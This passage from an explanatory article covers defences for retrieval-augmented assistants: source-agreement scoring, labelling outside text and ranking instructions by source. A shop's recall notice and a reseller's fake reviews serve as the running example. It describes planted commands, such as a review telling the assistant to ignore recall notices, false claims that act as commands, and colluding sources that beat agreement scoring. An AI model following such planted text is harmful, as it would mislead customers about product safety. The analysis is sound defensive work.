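Dekel and colleagues also found that planted documents work better when they resemble the genuine ones. For each question, they generated five candidates and planted either the one whose vector was closest to the average of the genuine documents or the one farthest from it. On NQ, the closest succeeded against SDAG 23% to 33% of the time, depending on the model, and the farthest 15% to 23%. With ordinary attention, their success rates differed by only 3 to 5 points. A reseller who copied phrases from the public recall notice would therefore make SDAG less effective, though probably still better than no defence.

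### Scoring sources by their agreement

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes software that decides which sources to trust before a model summarises them. It divides the sources into two random groups. A model drafts a summary of each group, splits it into single claims and records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The claims used to judge a source always come from the other group, so the source's author can't choose them.

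For a source $i$, another source $j$ and a claim $k$, the score is

$$\sigma_{ikj}=S(r_{ik},r_{jk})-S(r_{i\ell},r_{jm})$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is source $i$'s position on claim $k$. $S$ is 1 if both sources take the same position and 0 if they differ or either is silent. The second term compares their positions on two different claims, $\ell$ and $m$, to measure how often they would match anyway. The software averages each source's scores over all claims and all other sources, then removes any source whose average is below a threshold.

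The score is the rate at which two sources agree on the same claim minus the rate at which their answers match on different claims. Two sources that contradict every claim always match in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two accurate sources always agree on the same claim, but if half of the claims are true, their answers match on different claims only about half the time, so they score about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

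In the main test, each question had five sources with the right answer, one with a plausible false answer, and one with both a false answer and planted commands. A small Gemini model wrote the summaries. On NQ, 25% of ordinary summaries gave the right answer. This rose to 39% when the model kept only claims that most sources supported, and to 72% with source scoring. In a test of 43 questions with real web pages, accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

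Scoring is less suitable for a short document like the recall notice. If sources judge claims independently, the expected score is

$$E[\hat w_i]=2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\,\eta_i\,\Gamma_i$$

$\pi$ is the probability that a claim is true, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of claims that the source addresses. $\eta_i$ is the source's chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one. $\Gamma_i$ is the average of $\alpha\eta$ over the other sources. A source that addresses few claims has a low $\alpha_i$ and so a low score, even if it is always right. On NQ, the four detailed, accurate sources had average scores of 0.10 to 0.11, but the short, accurate one averaged 0.04, below the threshold of 0.06.

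### When colluding sources form a majority

Jiang and colleagues also tested four colluding sources that contradicted every claim. A score based on simple agreement with the majority gave the colluders about 0.93 and the truthful sources below zero. The new score gave the colluders almost exactly zero and the truthful sources about 0.03. With the threshold lowered to 0.01, 74% of the summaries were correct, compared with 8% when the model used every source.

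Sources that contradict everything are easy to discount, but a reseller's reviews would all tell the same false story, supporting the claims that fit it and contradicting those that don't. Suppose three sources are always right, five colluders are always wrong, every source addresses every claim, and half the claims are true. For a truthful source, two of the other seven are right and five are wrong, so $\Gamma$ is −3/7 and the formula gives an expected score of −0.21. For a colluder, three are right and four are wrong, so $\Gamma$ is −1/7, but its own $\eta$ is −1, so its expected score is +0.07. With a threshold of 0.06, the software would keep the colluders and remove the truthful sources.

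The proofs exclude this case by assuming that the other sources are informative on average. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources agree and one contradicts them, agreement alone gives no reason to believe the one. They suggest giving more weight to agreement with reputable sources. This would lower the score of reviews that contradict the shop's notice, but the notice's own score would still depend on how well the other sources agree with it. The shop would also have to exempt its notices from the threshold.

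### Marking outside text and ranking instructions

Developers can also keep all the passages in one context, mark the outside text and train the model to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, then any inside a document. If a kettle review contains an instruction to ignore recall notices, a model trained this way should disregard the instruction but still use the review as information about the kettle.

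This reduces the risk from planted commands but doesn't eliminate it. In the security-log tests, labelled fields helped much more with classifications than with summaries.

Marking does less against false claims, because they don't conflict with any instruction. The shop tells its assistant to answer from the passages, and the assistant is doing that when it repeats a review's claim about a withdrawn recall. Even if marking stopped every planted command, an attacker could switch to false claims. In the RobustRAG tests, these succeeded against undefended models 37% to 80% of the time with one planted passage in ten, which suggests how much risk would remain.

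Some planted text makes a false claim that has the effect of a command without containing one. For example, a review could state that the shop's assistant no longer handles recalls. A model that treats this as true will stop handling recalls, as if it had been instructed to.

Labels that show each passage's origin are more useful than a single "untrusted" label for everything the search returns, which would also cover the recall notice and so give the model no reason to prefer it to the review. The shop could mark its notices as its own records and instruct the assistant never to let a customer review override one. The model could then follow that instruction without having to work out which statement is true. The tests by Zhang, Jiang and Lu with a trusted verification record suggest that this could work, although nobody in those tests tried to forge the record.

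The shop's software has to add the labels itself and remove any imitations from reviews. It could also put a new random code in the labels for each request, so that a review written earlier couldn't contain the right code. A model might still treat a forged label without the code as real, so the shop would need to test for this.

The rule causes a problem when a customer is right. If the maker has withdrawn the recall and only a review mentions the withdrawal, the assistant will keep warning people about the kettle until staff update the notice.
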